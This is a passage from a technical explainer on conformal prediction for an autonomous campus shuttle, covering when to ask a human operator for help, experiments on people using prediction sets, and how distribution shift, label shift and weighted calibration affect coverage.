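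Training the planner to produce small sets can also reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a training penalty that applies when the set contains the right action and at least one other. It was tested with a small language model on errands in a grid world with six possible actions. At a 95% target, the untrained model asked for help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps and the extra penalty to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from making the model better at the task. At an 85% target, the penalty reduced requests from 3.7% to 1.0%.

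The system could also ask the model again before it asks a person. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) repeats a multiple-choice question with only the options in the prediction set. Language models answer more accurately when there are fewer wrong options, and the second round improved accuracy. However, the second answer is a single choice and doesn't have the coverage of the set it came from. Asking again also can't resolve a question that only the user can answer, such as which bowl they meant.

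For robots that output a long stream of small movements instead of choosing between a few plans, *INSIGHT* (2025) found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline. The most reliable help requests came from a model trained to recognise patterns of uncertainty over time.

Once the system has decided to ask a person, it can use the labels in the set to choose whom to ask. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) bases this choice on how accurately each expert has distinguished between exactly those labels in the past. An operator who is poor at identifying debris may still be the best at telling pedestrians from cyclists. The method needs only a small record of each expert's past answers, and adding an expert requires no retraining. An empty set has opposite meanings under the two scores, so the system sends the case to the most accurate expert overall when it uses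 the threshold score, but accepts the model's answer when it uses APS.

### Experiments with people

Researchers who show prediction sets to people use two designs. In a strict design, people have to choose a label from the set. In a lenient one, the set is advice and they can choose any label.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large experiment in which people classified images into 16 categories. They did better under the strict design, which only lets them choose from the prediction set. This restriction guarantees an error whenever the set omits the correct category, but it also prevents people from choosing wrong categories outside the set, and those errors can be more common. People were also more likely to be right when the set was smaller.

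Suppose people alone would label 800 of 1,000 images correctly. The prediction sets contain the true label for 950 images, and people who must choose from the sets label 90% of those 950 correctly, or 855, so overall accuracy rises by 5.5 percentage points. But if people alone would have been right about 30 of the 50 images whose sets omit the true label, the system has caused at least 30 errors. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. They developed a way to keep its frequency below a chosen limit, and found in data from two studies with people that less harm generally means lower accuracy. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the strict design to several people who choose from the same set.

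In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues tested the lenient design on 600 people online. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, 12 of them heavily distorted by effects such as blur, snow or frost. One group got no predictions, one saw the network's top label with its confidence, one saw the top ten labels with their confidences, and one saw a RAPS prediction set built for 95% coverage.

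On ordinary photographs, people shown prediction sets were no more accurate than those shown the other displays, and were sometimes less accurate. On distorted photographs, people were more accurate with the sets, especially when the sets were small. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) put that advantage at only four percentage points in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. They cite an older paper for the figure, but their description matches this experiment. Participants also tended to rely too much on all the predictions, even badly calibrated ones, and valued the sets no more than the other displays.

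Many of the sets were awkward to use. On undistorted images, 56% had at most one label, while nearly 5% had more than a hundred. The task also had 1,000 possible labels, far more than the 16 in the experiment where the strict design did better, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

The benefit of a set depends on how the person uses it. Ding and colleagues simulated two extreme users on their plant photographs. One always recognises the right species if the set contains it, so this user's accuracy equals the coverage. The other picks a species from the set at random, and is right half the time when a set of two contains the right species. When each species had its own cutoff, the sets averaged 780 species. If a set of that size contains the right species, a random pick has about a one in 780 chance of finding it.

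In 2024, Cresswell and colleagues argued in one paper that prediction sets improve people's decisions and in another that they can cause disparate impact, meaning that some groups benefit less than others. The earlier results point to one possible mechanism. If the shuttle's engineers use a separate cutoff to raise night-time coverage, the sets at night get larger. The operator may then get less help from them at night than by day, even though coverage is now equal.

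### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a prediction set doesn't determine the best action, because it doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. A rational person who had a calibrated probability for each label and knew how bad each mistake would be could calculate the best action.

Suppose the set is {debris, clear}, hitting debris costs 20 times as much as an unnecessary stop, and we ignore the labels outside the set. Driving on is then the better choice only if the chance of debris is below one in 21, or 4.8%. The operator also knows that the road here is clear in 90% of frames and has debris in 2%. Four of the ways of reading the set that Hullman and colleagues discuss lead to quite different conclusions:

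| How the operator reads the set | Chance of debris | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Only these labels are plausible, in their usual proportions | about 2% | Drive on |
| Both labels are equally likely | 50% | Stop |
| In past frames with this same set, 12% had debris | 12% | Stop |
| Prepare for the worst label in the set | not needed | Stop |

The third reading is the best available to someone who relies on the set alone, but it requires a record of how often each outcome occurred with each set. Hullman and colleagues warn that such estimates become unreliable with many labels. With a thousand labels, most sets would never occur twice. The shuttle's five labels allow only 32 sets, so its engineers could compile the record from labelled frames and display the percentages.

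The fourth reading is supported by a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues cite. It shows that someone who knows only the coverage and wants to protect against the worst case should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. This policy suits a vehicle approaching a possible pedestrian. It is less suitable for routine choices, because a label that barely made it into the set counts as much as the most likely one.

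Calibrating probabilities for many classes takes enormous amounts of data, and even calibrated probabilities reflect only the information available to the model. If the operator has heard that workers are felling trees beside the road, the operator should assign debris a higher probability than the model does. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't conclude that people should avoid prediction sets. A short list can save attention when there are too many possibilities to consider, and people don't use probabilities perfectly either. The strict design's better results also don't depend on anyone reasoning correctly about coverage. For the shuttle, it seems best to keep the set as the trigger and also show the operator the past frequencies.

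### Arranging the handover

The operator could see the labels in the set, only the size of the set, or just an alert with the camera image. Size alone is the least useful, because the right response depends on which labels are in the set. Labels direct the operator's attention to the right question, but they may lead the operator to overlook something that isn't on the list. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants formed their own opinion first and then checked it against the set, while others started from the set. An alert without labels forces operators to form their own opinion first, which probably takes longer. If the operator does see labels, a "none of these" button is essential, because without it the operator would have to choose a wrong label whenever the set omits the correct one.

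The number of requests has to fit the time available to answer them. If one operator looks after 20 shuttles, each shuttle sends three requests an hour, and a request takes 40 seconds on average, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 80 seconds. At four requests an hour from each shuttle, the operator is busy 89% of the time and the average wait exceeds five minutes. At five, requests arrive faster than the operator can answer them. A snowstorm could easily cause such an increase for all the shuttles at once.

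Raising α usually reduces requests but increases errors. Bary and colleagues note that with the threshold score, raising α too far increases requests again because more sets are empty. A better first step is to ask a person only when the answer would change the action. For {pedestrian, cyclist}, the shuttle can brake without asking. Only empty sets and sets that combine "clear" with another label leave open whether the shuttle should drive on.

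KnowNo's robot can stand still while it waits for an answer, but the shuttle is already moving and has to act before one arrives. A sensible interim action is to follow the worst-case rule and behave as if the most dangerous label in the set were true. The operator then decides whether the slow or stationary shuttle may continue. If stopping is safe at that spot, a late answer delays the shuttle without making it less safe. The scene may have changed by the time the answer comes, so the shuttle should build a new set from the current frame before it moves. If no answer comes, it should stay where it is.

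The operator also needs to know what triggered the shuttle's request. The operator can resolve an ordinary ambiguity, such as someone pushing a bicycle, by glancing at the image. If the trigger is a deer or the first snow of the year, the network's other outputs may be unreliable too, and the operator can't distinguish these cases from the set alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists work that separates ambiguity from difficulty in robot planning, and Yuan and colleagues' "none of the above" option similarly distinguishes an unclear request from an inability to fulfil it.

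The shuttle could compute a second conformal p-value that ignores the labels and ranks the new image's distance from familiar images against the same distances for calibration frames. A large set with an ordinary distance would produce the message "pedestrian or cyclist?", while an extreme distance would produce "unfamiliar scene". The engineers would have to test both messages on staged examples, including people with bicycles in ordinary weather and animals on the road. An extreme distance should also trigger a request whatever the size of the set, to catch cases where the deer gets the set {clear}.

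## How changed conditions break coverage, and whether set size shows it

Prediction sets don't always grow when conditions change, so the shuttle needs a separate check for unfamiliar images. The coverage theorem doesn't show whether the sets will grow, because it applies only to frames that are exchangeable with the calibration frames. Exchangeability can fail in several ways, and set size reflects some of them much better than others.

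### What can change

On the first foggy morning of the year, the camera produces images unlike any in the calibration set. The mix of images has changed, but the relation between image and label has not, since a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. This kind of change is called covariate shift.

In concept shift, the correct answer for the same image changes. A dark patch on the road is nearly always a shadow in summer and should be labeled "clear", but in October it is often a heap of wet leaves and should be labeled "debris". The model that estimates distances has a similar problem if a mechanic fits a wider-angle lens, because a car of the same apparent size is then closer than before.

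Class frequencies can change too. When term starts, cyclists might go from 5% of frames to 25%, even though they look the same as before. Coverage then falls if the sets miss cyclists more often than other classes. Figures in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) show how large this effect could be. They come from Pl@ntNet-300K, the collection of mostly rare plant species on which Ding and colleagues compared cutoffs. With a 90% target and the threshold score, one network's sets covered 90% of the photographs, but only 51% when every species counted equally. Coverage would therefore fall to 51% if all the species became equally common and the photographs of each stayed the same. The average set would grow only from 1.5 species to 2.0. With APS, coverage would fall to 65% and the average set would grow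 from 3.7 species to 13.8.

A separate cutoff for each class avoids this loss. If the sets cover every class at least 95% of the time, they also cover any mixture of those classes at least 95% of the time.

Dependence between frames is easier to overlook because it can spoil the calibration before the shuttle leaves the depot. If the engineers pool all their frames and split them at random, most calibration frames will closely resemble a frame in the training data, so the calibration scores and the cutoff will be too low. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured this effect by predicting the remaining life of simulated jet engines with 95% intervals. Each engine had many rows of sensor readings. When they kept each engine's rows together, plain residual intervals covered 96%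 of cases on new engines. When they drew the calibration rows at random, overall coverage fell to 90%, and coverage in the worst band of remaining life fell from 90% to 78%. The intervals were also 24% narrower, so the faulty calibration looked more precise. The shuttle's team should split its data by lap or, better, by day.

The shuttle's own behavior also affects the data it collects. Suppose a safety driver kept a steady speed during calibration, and ambiguous scenes made up 10% of the frames. The sets covered 77% of those and 97% of the rest, or 95% overall. In service, the shuttle slows to a third of its speed in ambiguous scenes, so the camera takes three times as many frames of them. They now make up 25% of all frames, and coverage falls to 92% although nothing on campus has changed. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) deals with feedback in which the model in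 use changes the data it receives. The guarantee holds if the engineers fix the model and then calibrate on fresh, independent data collected while that model is in use. On the shuttle, a new cutoff would also change when the vehicle slows down, so one round of recalibration might not be enough.

### How far coverage can fall

Suppose the calibration frames come from one distribution, $P$, and all the new frames come from another, $Q$. The total variation distance between them, $d_{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a single change like this, coverage can fall by at most that distance:

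$$P(\text{true answer} \in \text{prediction set}) \ge 1-\alpha-d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a short proof that coverage on the old and new frames differs by at most the total variation distance between their distributions, $P$ and $Q$. Any frame with its true label has some chance, over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, of scoring at or below the cutoff. Coverage is the average of that chance, over $P$ for the old frames and over $Q$ for the new ones. The bound follows because the chance lies between 0 and 1, and the averages of any such quantity under two distributions can't differ by more than their total variation distance.

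The actual loss may be much smaller. With a 90% target, say that a fifth of the frames now come from fog, where coverage is 60%, and that the rest are as before. Overall coverage is

$$0.8\times 90\%+0.2\times 60\%=84\%.$$

The distance between the old frames and the new mixture is at most 0.2, so the bound allows coverage as low as 70%. Even if the sets missed the true label on every foggy frame, coverage would still be 72%.

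In practice, nobody can calculate the distance between two distributions of camera images. The bound also holds for the distance between the distributions of scores, which is more manageable. If the university repaints the buildings along the loop, almost every image changes, but a network that ignores buildings will produce nearly the same scores.

The simple bound also assumes that all the calibration frames come from the same conditions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a version that needs no assumption about how the frames are related. Each calibration frame $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which the engineers choose without looking at the data, and the cutoff becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. Then

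$$P(\text{true answer} \in \text{prediction set}) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\,d_{TV}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big).$$

Here $Z$ is the sequence of calibration frames followed by the new frame, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with frame $i$ and the new frame swapped, and $R$ turns a sequence of frames into its scores. If the swap makes no detectable difference to the scores, frame $i$ adds nothing to the possible loss of coverage.

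Ordinary split conformal prediction gives every frame a weight of 1. Suppose ten of the shuttle's 99 calibration frames predate the new lens, the other 89 match current conditions exactly, and all the frames are independent. Each old frame adds at most 1/100 to the possible coverage loss, so coverage can fall by at most ten percentage points. Giving old frames less weight reduces the possible loss but also reduces the effective sample size.

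The weighted bound can be looser than the simple one. For independent frames, each distance in the sum can be almost twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped frames, so the simple bound is usually tighter after one abrupt change that affects only the new frames.

Both results limit how much coverage can change but don't indicate the direction. In an example from Barber and colleagues, coverage is too low if answers become noisier over time and too high if they become less noisy. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

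### Why the set can stay small in fog

With the shuttle's cutoff at 0.93, a label enters the set if the network gives it a confidence of at least 0.07. On one foggy frame, the network gives the five labels confidences of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. All five enter the set, and the shuttle stops. On the next frame, the fog hides a pedestrian so well that the image looks like an empty road, and the network gives "clear" a confidence of 0.97. The set contains only "clear", so the shuttle drives on without an alarm, as it did with the deer.

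Coverage and size measure different things, as their definitions show:

$$\text{coverage}=P\big(s(X,Y)\le\hat q\big),\qquad \text{average size}=\sum_{y}P\big(s(X,y)\le\hat q\big).$$

Coverage depends only on the score of the true label, $Y$, while average set size is the sum of all five labels' chances of being included. A set that loses the true label grows only if it gains enough wrong labels. That requires the network to spread its confidence more widely, which fog may or may not cause.

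Set size can't reveal a loss of coverage under pure concept shift, where the images have the same distribution as before and only their meaning has changed. The shuttle computes each set from the image alone, with a cutoff that the engineers fixed before launch, so the distribution of set sizes stays the same however far coverage falls. If wet leaves really look like the summer's shadows, no average, trend or threshold based on set size can detect them. Lawal and colleagues make the same point about every check that uses only the inputs.

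### Image experiments

Kasa and Taylor found that sets grow under covariate shift. They calibrated a network on ImageNet photographs with a 99% coverage target and tested it on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection whose makers copied the original selection process as closely as they could. The network's accuracy fell from 77% to 65%. Coverage fell from 99% to 97%, and the average set grew from 32 labels to 51. Average set size would have been a strong signal of a fairly small loss of coverage, although the share of sets that missed the true label tripled from 1% to 3%.

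A follow-up by Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, gives a much less comforting picture. With a 90% target and the threshold score, the same cutoff produced these results on three new image collections:

| Images | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 81% | 2.5 |
| ImageNet-R, drawings, cartoons and other renderings | 50% | 3.4 |
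| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool this type of network | 3% | 3.4 |

ImageNet-A is close to a worst case because its images were selected for having been misclassified by a network of this type. But coverage on the renderings was also far below the target, and their sets were the same size as those for ImageNet-A. Set size therefore gave no indication that coverage was much worse on one collection than on the other.

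Simple image damage can have almost as large an effect. When the researchers added random noise to ordinary ImageNet photographs, coverage was 79% at the mildest of five levels and 7% at the strongest. They also built a stream of images in which the type of damage varied and its severity gradually changed. Coverage averaged 59% over the stream and fell to about 20% in the worst run of 128 consecutive images. The average set size was 3.1 labels over the whole stream and never exceeded 3.6 in any run of that length, so an alarm based on a moving average of set size would have had very little change to detect.

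The different coverage targets may explain much of the contrast between the two papers. At a 99% target, the set includes labels in which the network has very little confidence, so a slight spread in confidence can add many labels, most of which a 90% target would exclude. If this is right, the shuttle's engineers could compute a second set at a much lower error rate and use its size only for monitoring. This second set still wouldn't catch the pedestrian in the fog if the network was confident enough in "clear".

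Adapting the network to the new conditions can make set size a worse signal. Kasa and colleagues tested a method called ETA, which keeps updating the network on unlabelled new images to make its outputs more decisive. On the renderings, coverage improved from 50% to 62%, but the average set shrank from 3.4 labels to 3.0. Across many kinds of image damage, the sets stayed small and varied little even where coverage was poor. The researchers call this undesirable because people expect larger sets when uncertainty is greater.

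Their own method measures how spread out the network's confidence is across the new images and enlarges all the sets accordingly. Its stronger version, used without updating the network, increased the average set on the renderings to 23 labels and raised coverage to 72%. The network's outputs therefore contained evidence of the change that the ordinary sets barely reflected. On ImageNet-A, sets of 15 labels still covered only 27% of the images.

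Medical images provide a more favourable case. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) tested a prostate cancer detection system on atypical tissue. Without conformal prediction, the system made 44 errors (25% of cases). With it, the system made three errors and flagged 143 predictions (80%) as unreliable, so the sets did respond to the unusual tissue. But a pathologist would still have had to examine four cases out of five, and if all three errors were among the roughly 36 unflagged predictions, about 8% of those were wrong.

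### Interval width under mild and severe shift

For numerical answers, the choice of score largely determines whether the set's width can change when conditions do. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a 95% target. Under mild shift, the new cases were concentrated at one end of the range but still overlapped with the old ones. Severe shift meant predicting beyond the range of the training data or in a new regime, such as an unfamiliar engine fault. The table gives average coverage for three of the conformal methods, and their average width under severe shift as a share of the full range of answers.

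| Score | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Quantile regression with decision trees | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Residual scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

The averages for mild shift also hide a weakness. Plain residual intervals covered 89% of cases overall but only 79% in the worst subgroup.

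Plain residual intervals have the same width for every input, so their width can't signal anything. Quantile intervals can vary in width, but a decision tree returns the same value for every input beyond its last split point. In one test, models predicted the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the training data. The tree-based quantile method predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m², the value it had learned for the largest glass area in the training data, while the true average was 25.4. Its interval didn't shift either, and coverage was 4%. Calibration couldn't fix this, because the cutoff came from buildings for which the predictions were not systematically too low.

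A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so its intervals widen on unfamiliar inputs. How fast they widen depends on the kernel, a function that sets how similar the answers for nearby inputs should be. On data from simulated ship turbines, switching from a standard kernel to the one that performed best on validation data lowered the conformal intervals' coverage from 100% to 54%. On the buildings, replacing the standard kernel in the same way raised coverage from 25% to 72%. Validation data from the old conditions therefore can't be used to determine the right kernel for the new ones.

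Width can be useful to an alarm even when coverage has failed, because an alarm mainly needs to rank cases by risk. Lawal and colleagues also tested a group of five separately trained networks whose intervals widen when the networks disagree. These intervals weren't conformal and covered only 60% of cases under severe shift. But in a typical dataset, wider intervals tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This supports using a score based on disagreement between networks for the shuttle's distance model, but it doesn't justify trusting the resulting interval in fog.

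One conformal method did produce a clear signal. It weights calibration cases more heavily when they resemble the new input, and returns an infinite interval when too few do. In the five datasets where the new inputs lay beyond the training range, it returned infinite intervals for 98% of cases. Its few finite intervals were not always reliable. On a dataset about concrete strength, it returned finite intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

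The benchmark's one field deployment came closer to concept shift. A low-cost sensor on an Italian street measured carbon monoxide, and the models were trained on readings from before December. In winter, at most 1.6% of the readings for any one input fell outside the earlier range, but the cold and the sensor's age had changed how the readings related to the actual carbon monoxide level. From December to March, the conformal quantile intervals covered between 86% and 93% of hours each month, compared with 93% to 97% of held-out hours from the earlier period. A Gaussian process without calibration covered only 69% to 74%. Tests on the months before December did not reveal the drop in coverage, because the change came with the season.

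Across all the datasets, methods whose predictions got worse under severe shift also tended to lose the most coverage (rank correlation 0.74). A few labelled cases from the new conditions can therefore reveal a problem that the widths don't.

### Auditing an older model

If the engineers have enough labelled frames from the new conditions, they can also make set size more informative. Recalibrating the old network on those frames restores overall coverage, but coverage in fog can still be low if high coverage on ordinary frames offsets it in the average. The same can happen with night and day frames.

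Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, found this pattern when they calibrated older networks on data that included some changed conditions. Standard sets reached the 90% target overall but fell well short on inputs that the network often got wrong. Their remedy adds a second, simpler model:

1. Split the new labelled data into two parts.
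2. On the first part, check whether the old network's top label was right, and train an audit model to predict this from the input and from signals such as the network's confidence.
3. Use the audit model's estimates to correct the old network's probabilities.
4. Calibrate prediction sets on the second part in the usual way.

Step 3 would be simple if the only labels were "obstacle" and "clear". Suppose the network gives "clear" a confidence of 0.97 on a foggy frame, but the audit model estimates that the network is right on only 60% of such frames. The corrected probabilities are then 0.60 for "clear" and 0.40 for "obstacle". The set is now much more likely to contain both labels, which would make an otherwise silent failure visible.

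Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on images of tumour tissue, 90% from the hospital that had supplied the training data and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled tumour images, the audited sets covered the unreliable cases more often than standard sets did, with a similar average size. Retraining the whole network on the same small sample gave unnecessarily large sets that didn't distinguish well between easy and hard cases. Another version of the method uses the audit model to divide inputs into groups and applies a coverage target to each group, like the separate cutoffs for day and night.

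The audit needs labelled examples of the new conditions, so it can't help the first time fog appears. It is also trained on only part of a small dataset, and a weak audit model helps little. The overall guarantee still requires future frames to resemble the new calibration data, including its share of fog.

### Labels that are not on the list

The deer is a different kind of problem because none of the five labels fits it, so even a set containing all five doesn't cover it. If 2% of frames show something without a label and the sets cover 95% of the others, overall coverage is 0.98 × 95%, or 93.1%. Setting a lower target error rate can raise overall coverage to at most 98%, and coverage on the frames with the deer stays at zero.

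One solution is to add a symbol for everything that isn't on the list. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) calls this symbol a "joker". The set {debris, joker} means that the object is either debris or something new, so it is correct for the deer. To decide when to include the joker, the method needs a way to judge how likely a new label is. Under the Dirichlet process, a classical model of steady discovery, the chance that the next label is new is $\theta/(\theta+n)$ after $n$ labelled examples, where $\theta$ describes how varied the world is. With $\theta$ at 2 and 998 examples, the chance is 0.2%. This model suits gradual discovery, such as a naturalist occasionally finding a new species, but it would be a poor guide to sudden changes, such as the university allowing delivery robots on the road.

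The other approach tests whether each image looks unfamiliar, as the distance-based p-value for the operator does. Ngnie's *CP-POL + PPI* combines prediction sets over the known labels with a calibrated novelty test, but also proves that no such test can work from the inputs alone without further assumptions.

Suppose the shuttle runs on two campuses. On the first, everyone who crosses the road is on foot. On the second, one in ten rides an electric scooter, for which the network has no label. If riders and walkers look exactly alike from the front at a distance, the two campuses produce the same images, and a test that uses only images will raise an alarm equally often on both. A test that rarely gives a false alarm on the first campus will therefore rarely detect a scooter on the second. To detect new kinds of object reliably, the test needs an assumption, such as that they look different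 from familiar ones. This assumption is reasonable for a deer in daylight but less so for a deer at night.

TRUECAM, a framework for AI systems that diagnose cancer from tissue images, checks for inputs outside the system's scope before it builds a prediction set. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026), whose researchers published the work in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, says the framework also removes image regions that are too ambiguous to judge and uses conformal prediction to keep diagnostic errors within an acceptable range. In tests on several cancer datasets, both specialised models and general-purpose foundation models were more accurate and robust with the framework than without it.

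A separate scope check makes sense for pathology because, without one, a slide showing an unlisted disease could get a confident one-label set. The check is a form of selection, like acting only on one-label sets, so the cutoff has to be computed from calibration slides that passed the same check. A slide showing an unlisted disease can still pass if it looks familiar, just as the shuttle can mistake a distant scooter rider for a pedestrian.

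## Correcting the sets for a known or bounded change

Nobody labels the shuttle's frames while it drives, so its engineers may have to respond to new conditions before they have new labels. They can restore the full guarantee only if they know exactly how the inputs have changed. If they know only a limit on the size of the change, they can keep a guarantee by making every set larger. If they have only unlabelled new images, they have to rely partly on heuristics.

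### Weighting the calibration frames

Suppose 10% of the shuttle's 1,000 calibration frames show fog, and the engineers know that 40% of its frames will in November. Foggy frames will then be four times as common as in the calibration set, and the others two-thirds as common. Giving each foggy frame's score a weight of 4 and every other score a weight of 2/3 makes the weighted calibration set match November's mix of foggy and fog-free frames.

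Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into an exact method, weighted conformal prediction. The weight $w(x)$ of an input is its probability density under the new conditions divided by its density under the old ones. For a new input $x$, calibration example $i$ gets the share

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j)+w(x)}.$$

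The remaining share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new input's unknown score. The cutoff is the smallest score at which the running total of shares reaches $1-\alpha$. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

The proof changes only one step of the original. It considers all $n+1$ frames without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each frame has the same chance of being the new one. After the change in conditions, the chance that a given dry frame is old and a given foggy one is new is proportional to $p(\text{dry})\,q(\text{foggy})$, where $p$ and $q$ are the old and new densities. The chance of the reverse is proportional to $p(\text{foggy})\,q(\text{dry})$. Dividing both by $p(\text{dry})\,p(\text{foggy})$ leaves the two weights, so each frame's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight.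 The labels cancel out because the relation between image and label is the same in both conditions.

Here is a small example with four calibration scores and a new frame of weight 2:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Infinite (new frame) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Running total | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

At α = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.8. At α = 0.1, the calibration scores hold less than 90% of the total weight, so no finite cutoff exists and the set contains all five labels. If the new frame has a weight of 6, the four calibration scores hold only 8/14 of the total weight, or 57%, and the set contains all five labels even at α = 0.2.

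This full set is a meaningful alarm because it appears when the new frame holds more than a share α of the total weight, which means the calibration set has too few comparable examples to support a cutoff. It does not depend on the network's confidence. If fog hides a pedestrian and the network gives "clear" a confidence of 0.97, a large enough weight on the frame still puts all five labels in the set, and the shuttle stops. The same mechanism produced the infinite intervals that Lawal and colleagues found beyond the range of their training data.

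The alarm is not very sensitive, though. At a 5% error rate, with 1,000 calibration frames whose weights average one, a new frame triggers it only if its weight exceeds about 53. November's foggy frames have a weight of 4, so they would never trigger it.

The cutoff now depends on the new frame's weight, so the system has to recompute it for each input, as *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. The shuttle can do this with little computation by storing the sorted scores with running totals of their weights and looking up the score that serves as the cutoff.

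### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make the cutoff depend heavily on a few examples. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size in the example with four scores is 8²/22, or about 2.9. For the November weights, it is 500 out of 1,000. With a 95% target, this reduction raises the standard deviation of the shuttle's actual coverage from about 0.7 to about 1.0 percentage points.

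Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils. They resampled the test data to favour certain frequencies and airflow conditions, aimed for 90% coverage and averaged over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and intervals using the true weights covered 90.8%. Weighting also made coverage vary more from split to split. The variation was about the same as for ordinary intervals calibrated on a sample of the weighted data's effective size.

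That match doesn't hold for every shift. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts that all reduce the effective sample size to 7/16 of the original. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage calculated from its variances is 1.6 percentage points if the weight falls on large scores, 1.1 if it falls on small ones, and 1.4 if it is unrelated to the scores. Foggy frames probably have large scores, so the shuttle's coverage would vary more than expected from the effective sample size.

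### Estimating the weights

Engineers rarely know the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no labels for the new inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of being new, its weight can be set to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, because any constant factor cancels out in the shares. On the aerofoil data, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage. That was an easy case, because each example had only five measurements and one of the two classifiers had exactly the right mathematical form for the shift.

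The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. To avoid this, the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. On the shuttle, such a limit could disable the alarm. With equal numbers of old and new frames, no weight could exceed 99. With 2,000 calibration frames and a 5% error rate, a full set requires a weight of about 105, so no frame could get a full set.

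Camera images have far more dimensions than the aerofoil data, so their density ratio is very hard to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using a simpler variable to compute the weights when that variable drives the change. If the images differ only because visibility is worse, the engineers can use readings from a roadside visibility sensor. This requires that the distribution of images at any given visibility stays the same, and that visibility does not affect the label except through the image.

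Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, prove that wrong weights lower coverage by at most half their average absolute error, with the weights scaled to average one over the old inputs. Suppose the engineers expect fog in 30% of November's frames, but the true share is 40%. They weight foggy frames by 3 and clear ones by 0.78, when the right weights are 4 and 0.67. Fog made up 10% of the old frames, so the average error is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11, or about 0.2, and coverage can fall by at most about ten percentage points. Ai and Ren also give a version that models how the scores depend on the input. Its main error term is the product of the errors in the weights and in this model, so a good estimate of one can make up for a poor estimate of the other.

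Good weights are not enough if the relation between image and label has also changed, as Barber and colleagues stress. The standard method also assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. The shuttle violates this assumption if the cutoff, which is computed from the calibration data, affects when the shuttle slows down and therefore which frames it records.

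### Changed class frequencies

When term starts and cyclists go from 5% of frames to 25%, the weights depend on the label instead of the image. Cyclist frames get a weight of 5 and all others 0.75/0.95, or 0.79. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove that the sets keep their full coverage if the weights are right and each class looks the same as before. The shuttle doesn't know the new frame's label, so each candidate label needs its own cutoff. The shuttle gives the new frame a weight of 5 when testing "cyclist" and 0.79 when testing "car".

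The engineers can estimate the new frequencies from the network's outputs, without labels. Suppose that before term the network output "cyclist" for 90% of cyclists and 2% of everything else, and that it now outputs "cyclist" on 24% of frames. If $c$ is the new share of cyclists, then $0.9c+0.02(1-c)=0.24$, which gives $c=0.25$. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove coverage with estimated weights only in the limit of unlimited data. In their test on wine quality ratings, coverage was close to the target with known weights and slightly below it with estimated ones.

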